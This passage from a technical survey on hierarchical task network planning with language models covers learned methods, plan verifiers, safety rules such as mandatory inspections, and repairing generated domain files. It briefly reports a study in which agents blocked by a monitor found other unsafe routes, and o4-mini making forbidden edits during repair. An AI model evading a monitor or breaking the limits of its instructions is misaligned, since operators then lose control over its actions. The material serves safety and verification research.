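task:        rescueSurvivor(?p, ?l)
conditions:  safeHaven(?h), at(?p, ?l), at(?d, ?h), empty(?d)
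subtasks:    fly(?d, ?h, ?l), pickUp(?d, ?p, ?l),
             fly(?d, ?l, ?h), drop(?d, ?p, ?h)
```

When the planner next has to rescue John, it can use this method without a query. The condition safeHaven(?h) comes from the task's preconditions, not from the regression. Without it, ?h could stand for any place where the drone is, and the drone would bring survivors there. Hogg's earlier learner adds the task's preconditions explicitly. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's printed rule includes only the regressed effects, but their sample method includes the safe-haven condition.

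The method is narrower than it needs to be. In the example, the drone started and finished at the haven, so the method uses one variable for both places. If a drone is waiting somewhere else, the method doesn't apply and the planner has to query ChatGPT again.

### The printed formula

One difference between the regression formula in Xu and Muñoz-Avila's paper and the standard one is that it returns the task's effects unchanged for the last action in the sequence, so it never regresses through that action. Applied literally to the rescue, it skips the drop and keeps "Maria is at the haven" as a condition. The finished method would require Maria to be at Zulu and at the haven at once, so it would never apply. The learned methods did save queries in the experiments, so the program presumably follows the standard definition.

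The printed formula also omits the condition about deletion. This does no harm for the original objects, because the planner has just run the sequence and passed the verifier task, so no action can have deleted a fact that was still needed. The omission matters only after the learner replaces objects with variables, because two variables may then stand for the same object.

### When two variables name one object

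In the first case, ?l and ?h are both the safe haven. A request to rescue John, who is already there, meets all the conditions. The drone flies from the haven to the haven, picks John up, makes the same flight again and puts him down. Each flight deletes the drone's position and adds it back, so the plan is valid but wasteful.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila prevent this with termination methods, which replace a task with an action that does nothing if the task's effects already hold. The planner must try these methods before the learned one, or it will still choose the pointless flights. For their logistics tests, Hogg and Muñoz-Avila changed the operators so that no vehicle could travel from a place to itself, which would also remove the problem here.

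Suppose ChatGPT had answered with eight actions that rescue Maria and then John from Zulu, for a task whose effects are that both are at the haven. Regression gives the conditions that ?a and ?b are both at ?l, and that the drone is empty and at ?h. If only John is at Zulu, these conditions hold with ?a and ?b both standing for John. The drone takes him to the haven, returns to Zulu and tries to pick him up again, which fails because he is no longer there.

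Checking the proviso would have revealed the problem. The sequence needs ?b to be at ?l before the first pickup, and that pickup deletes the fact that ?a is at ?l. The pickup deletes a fact that the sequence still needs only if ?a and ?b are the same person.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila state that a learned method achieves its task whenever its conditions hold. This example shows that the claim needs the extra condition that ?a and ?b differ. The planner is still sound without it, because it checks every action and would backtrack, but the missing condition wastes search and may lead to another query.

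Hogg had already described the remedy, which he calls strong generalisation. It adds conditions that keep variables of the same type distinct, and uses one variable wherever the example had one object. This can make a method too narrow. In one of his examples, a truck happened to start at the package's destination, so the learned method works only for trucks that start there. His alternative, weak generalisation, merges two variables only when one step supplies a fact that another needs. The truck can then start anywhere, but the method may also apply where it doesn't help.

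Side effects can also enter the library. If ChatGPT's answer for the plane leg had first unloaded another customer's parcel, the learner would store that step with the rest, and the regression would add a condition that some other parcel is on the plane. The planner could then unload another customer's parcel on every flight that carried one, without calling ChatGPT. HTN-MAKER, in Hogg's version, keeps an action only if it supplies a fact that the task or a later step needs, so it would drop the extra unload. Builders who store learned methods should apply the same filter and have someone review the methods before reuse.

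### How much learning helps

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner with GPT-4-turbo in two domains. Each logistics problem had five packages to deliver among three cities, and plans had from just over 50 to nearly 80 actions. Each search-and-rescue problem had one drone and five survivors, and plans had roughly 20 to 50 actions. They generated 10 problems per domain, removed one method from a complete hand-written library, and ran each problem three times. They repeated this for each of the eight logistics methods and nine search-and-rescue methods, with and without the learner. After each problem, they deleted whatever the planner had learned.

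The learner consistently reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems with it as without it, and often more. The learned methods lasted for only one problem, so the savings came from tasks repeated within that problem. A company that kept the methods for months would save more queries, but the tests don't show whether methods kept that long remain useful.

Learning can also raise the success rate. Suppose ChatGPT answers a query correctly 80% of the time, a problem needs the same missing task five times, and one wrong answer ruins the attempt. Without learning, the planner needs five correct answers, so if the answers are independent, its chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With learning, the planner reuses the method from the first correct answer in the other four cases, so its chance is 80%.

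The gap may be smaller in practice, because the planner can sometimes recover by backtracking and a learned method may not cover all five cases. Repeating the whole problem also helps. Without learning, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time, but could take 25 queries.

Neither version solved every problem, and success was particularly low when the researchers removed the method for deliveries between cities or the main search-and-rescue method. As in the earlier tests, ChatGPT then had to produce a long sequence in one answer, and the planner had no smaller tasks to fall back on.

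The learner also cannot produce recursive methods, which split a task into some work and a smaller version of the same task. A hand-written method for checkSurvivors rescues one survivor and then calls checkSurvivors again, so it works for any number of survivors. ChatGPT's answers in this system contain only primitive tasks, so the learner can store only a fixed sequence of these. From a place with two survivors, it learns a method that rescues exactly two, so a place with three needs another query and another method.

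### Letting the language model name compound tasks

A later version, ChatHTN+, lets the language model include compound tasks in its answer, so the learner can build methods at several levels. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this planner with no initial methods. It solved logistics and search-and-rescue problems but failed on medium and large problems in two harder domains: a factory domain from the 2020 planning competition and the logistics domain with its names disguised.

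The failures came from answers that were reasonable for the current task but wrong for the whole problem. For example, if the language model picks an airport that has no plane, the planner doesn't detect the mistake until it tries to plan the flight. The planner has no way to identify which earlier choice caused the failure, so it backs up one step at a time and may query the language model at each step. On larger problems, it reached the limit of 30 prompts before it found the mistake.

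The remedy in the paper is to learn methods on tiny problems before the real work starts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a small random problem and ask the language model for a plan, along with a list of the compound tasks it accomplishes and the actions that belong to each.
2. Run the plan against the operators and check that the main task's effects hold at the end.
3. For each compound task, record the state just before its actions begin. That state and the task form one practice problem.
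4. Give the practice problems to the learner, from the simplest tasks up to the main one.

A nine-action delivery yields four practice problems. Three are the legs of the journey, each starting from the state the plan had reached at that point. The fourth is the whole delivery from the initial state. By then the learner has methods for the legs, so the language model only has to list three compound tasks.

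With this preparation, the planner also solved larger problems in the harder domains and needed few further queries. In the two simpler domains, practice used more tokens overall than learning on demand. Hand-designed practice problems worked even better, and the planner then needed no queries during testing in any domain, but an expert had to design them. Practicing before deployment also lets a company with many similar deliveries read the learned methods before using them.

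## What a checked plan guarantees when a language model wrote the domain

A planner tests a plan against its domain model. When a language model has written part of that domain model, the parcel company needs to know what a passed test covers. This involves four separate claims, and no program tests all of them.

| Claim | What tests it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The actions can run in this order | The planner, a plan validator or an HTN plan verifier | An operator with a wrong precondition or effect |
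| The plan follows from the methods | A planner that uses only its library, or an HTN plan verifier | A method with a missing or harmful step |
| The requested effects hold at the end | The planner or a validator, if there is a goal formula; verifier tasks | A wrong goal, or damage that no stated effect covers |
| The domain model matches the world | No planner or plan checker | Whatever experts, records and trials have missed |

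*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the plan validator VAL as testing whether each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and whether the final state satisfies the goal. VAL does not check methods, so it also accepts plans that the method library cannot produce.

None of these programs can test whether the domain model matches the world, because the model is the only description of the world they have. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that a robot's plan can pass verification and still rely on outdated sensor data or on a movement that the geometry rules out.

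### An impossible plan that passes

Suppose a language model writes the drive operator like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?l ?m - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?l) (same-city ?l ?m))
  :effect (at ?t ?m))
```

The effect should also contain (not (at ?t ?l)), which removes the truck from the place it has left. Without that line, the truck is in two places after its first journey.

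The company now asks to have a vase, and then a box of books, moved from officeA to airportA. The planner uses the truck-ready method for each and returns six actions.

| Action | Truck's position in the planner's state | Truck's real position |
|---|---|---|
| load(truckA, vase, officeA) | officeA | officeA |
| drive(truckA, officeA, airportA) | officeA and airportA | airportA |
| unload(truckA, vase, airportA) | officeA and airportA | airportA |
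| load(truckA, books, officeA) | officeA and airportA | airportA, so nobody can load the books |
| drive(truckA, officeA, airportA) | officeA and airportA | |
| unload(truckA, books, airportA) | officeA and airportA | |

The plan passes every check:

- **Parser:** the file has valid syntax, and every name is declared.
- **VAL:** the second load needs the truck and the books at officeA, and both facts are in the state. Both parcels end at airportA, as the goal requires.
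- **HTN plan verifier:** the six actions are two uses of truck-ready, whose conditions hold each time.
- **Verifier tasks:** each parcel is at airportA when its task ends.

Running more checkers on the same file won't catch the error, because they all compute the state from the same faulty `drive` operator. A checker with a correct version of the operator would reject the plan at the fourth action.

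A missing deletion is hard to notice because it leaves extra facts in the state. In this domain, preconditions and goals only require facts to be present, so an extra fact can never block an action. Every plan that works with the correct operators also works with the faulty ones, and so do some impossible plans. Testing the file with known good plans will therefore never expose the error. The faulty file still gives a correct plan for the single nine-action delivery from earlier sections, because no vehicle has to return.

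*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) examined a random sample of 20 problems with no plan or a wrong one, and found that incorrect effects were a common error in the generated domain files. In one case, lifting a block did not make the block beneath it clear. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors from failed trials with OpenAI's o3-mini. Most errors that appeared in simulation came from missing or wrong preconditions or effects, and other errors were not triggered. Even successful trials could contain such errors, because the plan never used the faulty part of the file. Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a successful run is still weak evidence that the whole file is right.

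### When one language model writes the operators and the checks

Success conditions can catch a faulty operator only if they don't contain the same fault. Suppose the aircraft manual gives a maximum load of 1,000 pounds, but the company records weights in kilograms. A language model overlooks the units and gives the plane's loading operator the precondition "total load at most 1,000". It then gives the flight the success condition "the plane took off with a load of at most 1,000".

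Four crates of 200 kilograms each weigh 800 kilograms in total. The precondition and the success condition both hold, so the planner returns a plan to fly about 1,760 pounds in a plane that can carry 1,000 pounds. If an expert had written the success condition from the manual, the limit would have been 454 kilograms, and the planner would have rejected the plan.

The value of the second check depends on how independent it is. If two authors each misread one rule in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same rule about once in a hundred rules. If both texts come from the same misreading, up to one rule in ten can be wrong without being detected. Prompting the same language model again with the same manual falls somewhere between these cases.

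The same problem affects checks made while someone is writing the library. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses legality criteria, which test whether a method's subtasks carry out the effects stated for its compound task. These criteria can expose a method that contradicts the stated effects, but not a mistake that the method and the effects share.

Asking a language model to review the files has worked poorly. In a preliminary experiment, *Text2World* (2025) asked one to find errors of meaning in generated PDDL domains. The model was right 55% of the time and caught 45% of the faulty domains, which is close to guessing. That result is old, but the critic that Rosa and colleagues tested in 2026 was also unreliable.

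Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies and identify writing specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. A program can prove a plan correct against a wrong description, which they call false assurance. Rosa and colleagues report much higher figures, but for language models that received a correct domain file, so those figures don't show how often a newer language model writes correct operators.

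### Checking that a plan follows from the methods

HTN plan verification checks whether a sequence of actions solves a problem instance under a given domain model. This might be needed when a person has edited the plan, a language model wrote it, or the planner may have bugs. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) point out in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* that without this check, users have to trust the planner's implementation, which matters most in safety-critical uses such as flying.

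For a classical plan, the checker replays the actions and tests the goal. An HTN verifier must also find a way to split the initial tasks into exactly these actions, and the plan doesn't record which method produced which action. In the 15-action plan from the earlier interleaving example, two parcels share three journeys. Each journey could belong to the vase's task or the books' task, so there are eight ways to assign them. All eight work, but in a plan with dozens of parcels and strict ordering rules, most assignments may fail.

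*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that HTN plan verification is NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm a valid way of splitting the tasks if it is given one, but no known program finds one quickly in every case. Confirming is quick because a plan of n actions and a library with c compound tasks never need as many as n(c + 1) intermediate task lists, if removing tasks that need no action counts as part of the previous step. For the nine-action delivery and its three compound tasks, that means fewer than 36 lists.

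Verifying an HTN plan is NP-complete even when the action sequence is known to be executable, and even when the actions have no preconditions or effects. According to *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), verification remains hard for some very simple partial orders without compound tasks, but becomes easy if the tasks form a single chain.

Total order therefore makes a large difference, at least after grounding, which replaces every variable with actual objects. Grounding can take a lot of computation. The truck-ready method has four variables, so with 100 packages, 10 trucks and 50 locations it has 2.5 million versions before the planner discards the impossible ones. Lauer and colleagues study verification directly on the ungrounded file. There, how hard verification is in the worst case depends on whether the library has empty methods, which have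 no subtasks because the work is already done.

| Form of the domain model | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ungrounded, no empty methods | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Ungrounded, with empty methods | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time, while EXPTIME-complete problems certainly take exponential time in the worst case. Real libraries are usually much easier than the worst case. Empty methods are common but avoidable. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 totally ordered domains and 8 of the 11 partially ordered ones had none.

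Researchers have built verifiers in three ways.

A plan from a totally ordered library can be checked by parsing, because the library works like a grammar in which compound tasks are phrases, methods are grammar rules and actions are words. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) adapts CYK, a standard parsing algorithm, to do this. For each stretch of consecutive actions, starting with the shortest, the program lists the compound tasks that could have produced it. It uses a method only if the method's preconditions hold in the state just before the stretch begins. A nine-action delivery has 45 stretches. Actions 1 to 3 could come from truckTransport(pkg, officeA, airportA), actions 4 to 6 from planeTransport, and actions 7 to 9 from the last truck journey. The by-air method joins these three tasks, so transportPackage(pkg, officeA,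 officeB) goes on the list for actions 1 to 9. The program accepts the plan because that is the initial task.

*Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2022) translates plan verification into a new HTN problem that any HTN planner can solve. Lauer and colleagues give a version for ungrounded files. Their version adds a step counter and a record of each action to the state, and its goal requires the record to match the given plan. The planner can succeed only by producing that plan from the methods. On problems from the 2020 planning competition, the 2022 translation outperformed the earlier verifiers.

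In *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, Lin, Behnke and Bercher translate plan verification into a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a task tree of limited height yields the plan. If the formula can't be satisfied, the program raises the limit and tries again. Their verifier outperformed the translation into a planning problem on partially ordered problems. Rejecting a bad plan can take longer than accepting a good one, because the program has to try every height up to a calculated maximum.

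A planner can save the verifier most of this work by storing the complete task tree, with each action in its place. The verifier then only has to compare each decomposition with the library.

### Method conditions that lapse

When tasks are partially ordered, a verifier also needs a rule for when a method's conditions must hold. HDDL lets them become false before the method starts, while SHOP2 requires them to hold when the method's first action runs. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) shows how much the two rules can differ.

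In his example, a robot must ship an order and service its loading bay, either one after the other or interleaved. The service closes the bay and later reopens it. Shipping consists of actions a, b and c, where a must come before b, and c can come at any time. The methods for shipping require the bay to be open, but the actions have no preconditions. The five actions can run in 30 sequences.

Under HDDL's reading, all 30 are valid, because the planner can test the conditions at the start, while the bay is open. Under SHOP2's reading, 19 are valid. In ten of the other 11, a runs while the bay is closed. In the eleventh, c starts the shipment while the bay is closed, and a and b follow after it reopens.

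The same file can therefore describe two different sets of plans. Verifiers based on parsing generally use SHOP2's reading and those based on translation follow HDDL's, so a plan can pass one and fail the other. If a language model copies a method from a SHOP2 library into HDDL line by line, the method loses some of its protection, and no parser reports an error. The two readings agree if every method and the initial task list are totally ordered, so a company that doesn't need interleaving can avoid the problem.

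The authors of HDDL chose the weaker reading because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one into ordinary HTN planning. Oates found a translation that adds only two facts, free and lock, to the state:

1. At the start, free is true and lock is false.
2. Before a method's subtasks, the translation adds a checking action. This requires the method's conditions and free, then replaces free with lock.
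3. The translation makes a version of the method for each subtask that could come first, and marks that subtask.
4. The first action of the marked subtask requires lock and changes it back to free.
5. Every other action requires free, so nothing else can run between the check and the method's first action.

If a method's first subtask is itself compound, the check for that subtask's method runs while the lock is on. A full enumeration of the shipping example gives exactly the 19 orders, and Oates proved the general result in Lean. The translated file grows at most quadratically, and only linearly if every method is totally ordered.

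Under SHOP2's reading, a method's precondition still has to hold only when the method starts. In some of the 19 orders, the robot begins shipping, closes the bay and then continues shipping. If the bay must be open for every shipping action, the builder should make this a precondition of a, b and c. No shipping action can then occur between the bay's closing and reopening, which leaves 12 orders that both readings accept.

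### Bounded behaviour and how gap filling weakens it

A system has bounded behaviour if it can produce only plans that its method library admits. An expert can then review the library once instead of reviewing every plan. If each method for the plane leg includes an inspection, and no other method puts a parcel on a plane, no parcel flies without an inspection.

Suppose the company's only method for planeTransport is inspect, load, fly, unload, and the inspect action requires a working scanner. If the scanner at airportA breaks, SHOP will try the method, find that inspect can't run, and report failure. This is correct because an uninspected parcel shouldn't fly.

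ChatHTN instead queries ChatGPT. The prompt leaves out the company's methods, so it doesn't mention that inspection is mandatory. ChatGPT answers with the steps load, fly and unload.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Can each action run? | Yes, because load doesn't require an inspection |
| Is the parcel at airportB afterwards? | Yes, so the verifier task passes |
| Does the reviewed library admit the plan? | No, but ChatHTN doesn't test this |

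ChatHTN's soundness proof still holds, since it covers only executability and the stated effects. The operators and effects, rather than the methods, now limit which plans the planner can accept. Where no method applies, it can accept any executable sequence of actions that achieves the task.

If the company also uses the learner that Xu and Muñoz-Avila built, the learner permanently stores the shortcut as a new method without human approval, and none of the method's conditions mentions inspection. After the scanner is repaired, the planner may still choose the shortcut if it comes before the original method in the list.

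An HTN plan verifier can detect this if the company runs it with the reviewed library instead of the enlarged one. It would reject the plan because no reviewed method produces a flight without an inspection. The company could then carry out the plans that pass and send the rest to a person.

### Keeping a mandatory step mandatory

The most direct remedy is to put the rule in the operators. The company can replace load with load-truck and load-plane, and give load-plane the precondition inspected(p), a fact that only the inspect action adds. ChatGPT's shortcut then fails at its first action, and any method the learner stores must either include the inspection or require inspected(p) as a condition.

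The drawback is that someone has to foresee every rule and decide when each fact expires. If no action deletes inspected(p), a parcel inspected on Monday could be opened and repacked, then fly on Friday without a second inspection. Legitimate exceptions, such as empty crates, need their own operators. If a language model writes the operators, an expert has to review these rules with particular care.

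Another remedy is to constrain the whole plan, separately from the operators. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that tests plans for language-model agents in this way. One of its rules requires that before every flight cancellation, the plan has checked that the same reservation has no flown segments, and that the check came out true. While analysing a plan, the system keeps a log of the relevant calls, which exists only for the proof. In the paper's example, a plan cancels a reservation without the check, so the log has a cancellation but no matching check. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, reports an error, and the system rejects the plan and names the failed rule.

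The parcel company's rule would be that a parcel must pass inspection before every action that loads it onto a plane. A short program can test this by reading the finished plan from start to end, whether the steps came from an expert, a planner or ChatGPT. But a test at the end can only reject the plan, and the planner then has to find another one. The rule also has to be right, and a language model can make mistakes when translating it from a safety manual. *Soteria* tests each sub-plan separately, and the parent plan relies only on the sub-plan's stated results, not its individual steps. A builder who divides plans this way has to attach each rule at the level where its steps occur.

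Finally, a person can approve every new method before the planner reuses it. This can catch violations of rules that nobody wrote down, but it is slow, and a parcel may have to wait overnight for a reviewer. The methods in Xu and Muñoz-Avila's experiments had around 15 conditions and subtasks, so reading one takes some care. To limit the workload, the company could ask for approval only after a complete plan has passed the automatic checks. Approving methods one at a time also doesn't show how they interact. In earlier work by the same research group, methods learned from one plan always gave correct results, but methods learned from several plans sometimes combined into plans that failed.

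Strict rules can also leave an agent with little that it can do. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain. An HTN planner has an advantage because it can try alternatives before any action is carried out, but it will return no plan if it lacks a safe method for the case at hand.

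### What recursion does to the bound

A method library can bound a planner's behaviour and still allow infinitely many plans. With the original four-method library, a delivery takes at most nine actions. Adding the recursive get-to method from the HDDL transport domain lets a truck pass through any number of intermediate stops. The library then allows a plan in which the truck circles the city a thousand times before delivering the parcel, although a planner with a sensible search order is unlikely to return it.

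A reviewer can still establish some facts about all of these plans by reading each method once. If every method that puts a parcel on a plane inspects it first, then every plan inspects each parcel before flying it, however long the plan is. But reading the methods one by one can't show that a plan stays within a total, such as one flight or 50 litres of fuel, because a recursive method can repeat a permitted step without limit.

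Banning recursion lets a builder calculate the length of the longest possible plan. It also makes planning decidable even with partial order, according to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024). However, the library loses general methods such as the recursive one for checkSurvivors. A less severe restriction is to allow only tail recursion, in which the repeated task must come last, as it does in checkSurvivors. Planning stays decidable, and Oates's translation preserves this structure. A builder can also keep recursion and limit the length or cost of the finished plan, but this may reject a rare job that needs a long one.

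A newly approved method can introduce recursion without mentioning its own task. Suppose truckTransport splits into get-to and other steps, and a new method for get-to includes truckTransport. Neither method is recursive alone, but together they form a loop. A program can find such loops by drawing an arrow from each compound task to the compound tasks in its methods and looking for a cycle. This test is fast enough to run every time the library changes.

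## Testing and repairing a generated domain model

The plan checks in the previous section take the domain model as given, so they can't show whether the language model wrote it correctly. Testing the domain model requires outside evidence, which can also guide repairs. This evidence can include cases whose answers the company already knows, plans that worked or failed in practice, a trusted reference domain model if one exists, and an expert's review of each method.

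### Visible failures and silent ones

Puerta-Merino and colleagues sort L2HP's faulty outputs into four classes, according to where in the process the problem appears.

| Failure | Example from the parcel library | What the builder sees |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | The answer lists the methods without the heading that the template requires | The parser cannot extract the methods |
| Syntax error | A method uses unload-truck, but the operator is called unload | The planner refuses to load the file |
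| No plan | The unload operator doesn't record where the package is afterwards | The search ends without a plan |
| Wrong plan | The by-air method leaves out the last truck journey | Six actions and no error message, with the parcel still at airportB |

A wrong plan is the hardest failure to notice because no program stops or reports an error. Even comparing the generated domain model with a correct reference model would not settle whether it is correct, according to Puerta-Merino and colleagues, because the two can describe the same task in different but equally valid ways.

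A "no plan" result may mean that the domain model is faulty, that the planner ran out of time, or that the request is impossible.

### The tests, in order

The tests below start with cheap automatic checks and end with the expert, whose time costs most.

| Test | Case for the parcel library | Likely fault if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Every domain and problem file | A malformed definition |
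| 2. Load | The smallest problem | An undeclared name or a wrong type |
| 3. Solve known cases | The nine-action delivery, a delivery across town, a parcel that has already arrived | A missing method or effect, or a condition that is too strict |
| 4. Refuse unsolvable cases | A delivery to the other city when there is no plane | A missing condition, for example one that keeps trucks within a city |
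| 5. Accept valid reference plans | Past deliveries from the company's records | A method or operator that is stricter than the real work |
| 6. Reject invalid plans | Loading books at officeA after the truck has left | A missing condition or deletion |
| 7. Expert review | Each method, with one plan that uses it | Anything the cases don't cover |

Tests 3 and 5 detect a domain model that is too strict, and tests 4 and 6 detect one that is too loose. Testing only with successful deliveries will never reveal a missing deletion, because the omission leaves every good plan valid.

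Each unsolvable test problem should have a solvable counterpart that differs in one fact. For example, a correct library returns no plan for a delivery between cities when there is no airplane, but so does a library with no working method for such deliveries. If the planner solves the problem with the airplane and finds no plan without it, the missing airplane is the likely reason. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues included an unsolvable problem for each domain when they tested ChatHTN.

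Reference plans should go through both VAL and an HTN plan verifier. If VAL rejects a plan known to work, the fault is in the operators or the problem file. If only the HTN verifier rejects it, the fault is in the methods or their conditions. Invalid plans should also go through both, because VAL would accept the earlier example of a flight without an inspection.

For each invalid plan, the builder should record which action ought to fail. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses tests like this. In the earlier plan where truckA collects the books from an office it has already left, the fourth action should fail. If the first action fails instead, the domain model is rejecting the plan for the wrong reason, but a test that checks only for rejection would still pass.

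A repair loop can use failed reference plans as feedback. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), VAL tests a set of valid plans against the generated domain and produces one message for each plan it rejects. The system picks a message at random, asks the language model for a new domain and tests again, until every plan passes or time runs out. When an action cannot run, the fault may be in the definition of an earlier action that leaves out an effect. A builder should keep some plans out of the loop for a final test, since the language model can adjust the domain to fit the plans it has seen.

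Expert review comes last because it is slow. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) cites an earlier project in which an expert needed 59 rounds to correct the actions of a single domain. For each method, the expert should ask whether the steps complete the task, whether a mandatory step is missing, and when staff would work differently. After any correction, the builder should rerun all the tests and add the case that exposed the fault to them.

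### Comparing a generated domain with a reference

Researchers who test language models often have a correct domain to compare the generated one with. A company may have one too, for example when it asks a language model to rewrite an old file.

One measure compares the operators fact by fact. Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, define the action reconstruction error between an action a and its generated version a′ as

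ARE(a, a′) = |pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

where △ picks out the entries that appear in only one of two sets. An error of zero means that the two actions are identical. Later studies often use F1 scores instead. Precision is the share of generated entries that are in the reference, recall is the share of reference entries that the generated version contains, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

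Oswald and colleagues consider the action reconstruction error a poor measure of quality, because some differences don't change what an action does. They propose a second measure, heuristic domain equivalence. A planner finds plans for the same problems with the generated domain and the reference domain, and a validator tests each domain's plans in the other. The domains count as equivalent if every plan passes. A failed plan proves that the domains differ, but they may still differ if every plan passes, since the test covers only some plans for some problems.

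Two variants of the parcel operators show how the measures can give conflicting results. In version A, three operators each add an extra fact that their preconditions already guarantee: drive adds same-city(l, m), load adds at(v, l) and fly adds airport(m). Version B is identical to the reference except for the previous section's faulty drive operator, which doesn't delete the truck's old position.

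| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Total action reconstruction error | 3 | 1 |
| Average F1 for effects | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Parcel and truck at officeA, parcel wanted at airportA | Same three-action plan as the reference | Same three-action plan as the reference |
| Parcel at officeA, truck at airportA, parcel wanted at airportA | Same four-action plan as the reference | A three-action plan that the reference rejects |
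| Behaves like the reference | Always | No |

Version B looks closer to the reference on both fact-by-fact scores, but it is the faulty version. In the last problem, it still records the truck as being at the airport after the truck has driven to the office, so its planner unloads the parcel at the airport without driving back. The cross-check finds this fault only if at least one test problem requires a vehicle to return to a place it has left.

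The cross-check can also reject a domain that solves the same problems as the reference. Suppose version C adds an operator called deliver, which loads, drives and unloads in one step. Every delivery possible with version C is also possible with the reference, but a plan that uses deliver won't run there. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, call two domains functionally equivalent if they can solve the same problems, even with different plans. Their tool uses a planner to find and remove such shortcut operators, then a logic solver to match the remaining predicates, whatever their names. It confirmed the equivalence of every domain they examined in under 43 seconds, but it can't always decide when two operators have the same effects. Functional equivalence may also be too lenient for a company that inspects parcels before loading, because deliver has no separate loading step for the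 inspection to precede.

These measures were tested only on classical domains. Two HTN libraries with identical operators have a reconstruction error of zero, even if one of them omits the inspection from its flight method. An HTN cross-check would have to use an HTN plan verifier to test each library's plans against the other library. No exact test can work for every pair of libraries, because totally ordered methods work like a context-free grammar, and no program can always decide whether two such grammars produce the same sequences.

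### Repairing methods from a plan that should be valid

The link with grammars also helps with repair. Lutalo and Bercher (2026), in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, start from a plan and a library that ought to allow it but whose methods lack some actions. The task is to insert the fewest actions that let the methods produce the plan. Inserting actions into methods can't make an impossible plan executable, so the state can be ignored and the problem becomes one of repairing a grammar.

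The procedure has three steps:

1. A program removes every method that can't contribute to the plan. This includes methods that use an action missing from the plan and methods whose shortest result is already longer than the plan, since insertions only make them longer.
2. It replaces all names with numbers and labels, and a language model proposes insertions. The language model may not delete, reorder or create rules.
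3. A parser checks whether the repaired grammar produces the plan.

For the faulty flight method from earlier, which lacks its unload, the prompt would contain something like this:

```
A1 -> A2 A3 A4
A2 -> 1 2 3
A3 -> 4 5
A4 -> 7 8 9
Target sequence: 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
```

The numbers stand for the nine actions of the delivery. A1 stands for the whole delivery, and A2, A3 and A4 stand for its three legs. Action 6, which unloads the plane, is missing. The masking prevents the language model from reproducing a library it saw in training, so it has to work from the structure alone.

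Masking also removes a useful clue. The language model can put action 6 at the end of A3, at the start of A4, or between A3 and A4 in the rule for A1. Each repair takes one insertion and makes the plan valid. But if the action goes at the start of A4, the last truck journey always begins by unloading a plane, and the library can no longer deliver a parcel already on the ground at airportB. A second reference plan for that case would rule this repair out. Lutalo and Bercher's method takes only one plan, but they suggest extending it to several valid and invalid plans.

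They tested the technique on 156 faulty libraries from the 2020 planning competition. Earlier researchers had made these by removing actions from methods with a 30% probability. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B repaired 140. The only earlier technique, which turns the repair into a new HTN planning problem, repaired 57 when it searched for the smallest repair and 76 with a faster search that accepts larger ones. Each technique had 20 minutes per library, though the language models ran on more powerful hardware.

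The gap was widest where the earlier method ran out of time. In the Depots domain, o4-mini repaired 17 of 20 libraries, while the smallest-repair search repaired four and the faster search repaired three. The earlier method did better only in Childsnack, where it repaired all ten libraries and o4-mini repaired nine. o4-mini matched the smallest repair in 42 of the 57 libraries for which it was known.

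o4-mini failed 11 times. In two cases it made a kind of change that the prompt forbade, and in the other nine the repaired library still couldn't produce the plan. The automatic checks caught all 11 failures. Failures were noticeably more common for plans with more than about 40 actions, so a builder with long procedures could try repairing one compound task at a time.

This is good evidence that language models can restore missing actions in a totally ordered library, but weaker evidence about libraries that a language model wrote, whose errors are less random than those in the test. The repair technique can't remove unwanted actions, correct the order of actions, add missing methods, or fix wrong types and arguments. Its formal setting gives methods no conditions, so it can't fix a condition that is too strict or too loose. It also can't fix the faulty drive operator, because it changes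 only methods.

### Finding faults in operators

HDDL takes its operators from PDDL, so research on faulty PDDL actions applies to that part of a domain model. The researchers in the rest of this section tested only classical domains, so their findings are not direct evidence about HDDL methods. Of the repair experiments covered here, only Lutalo and Bercher's used hierarchical domain models.

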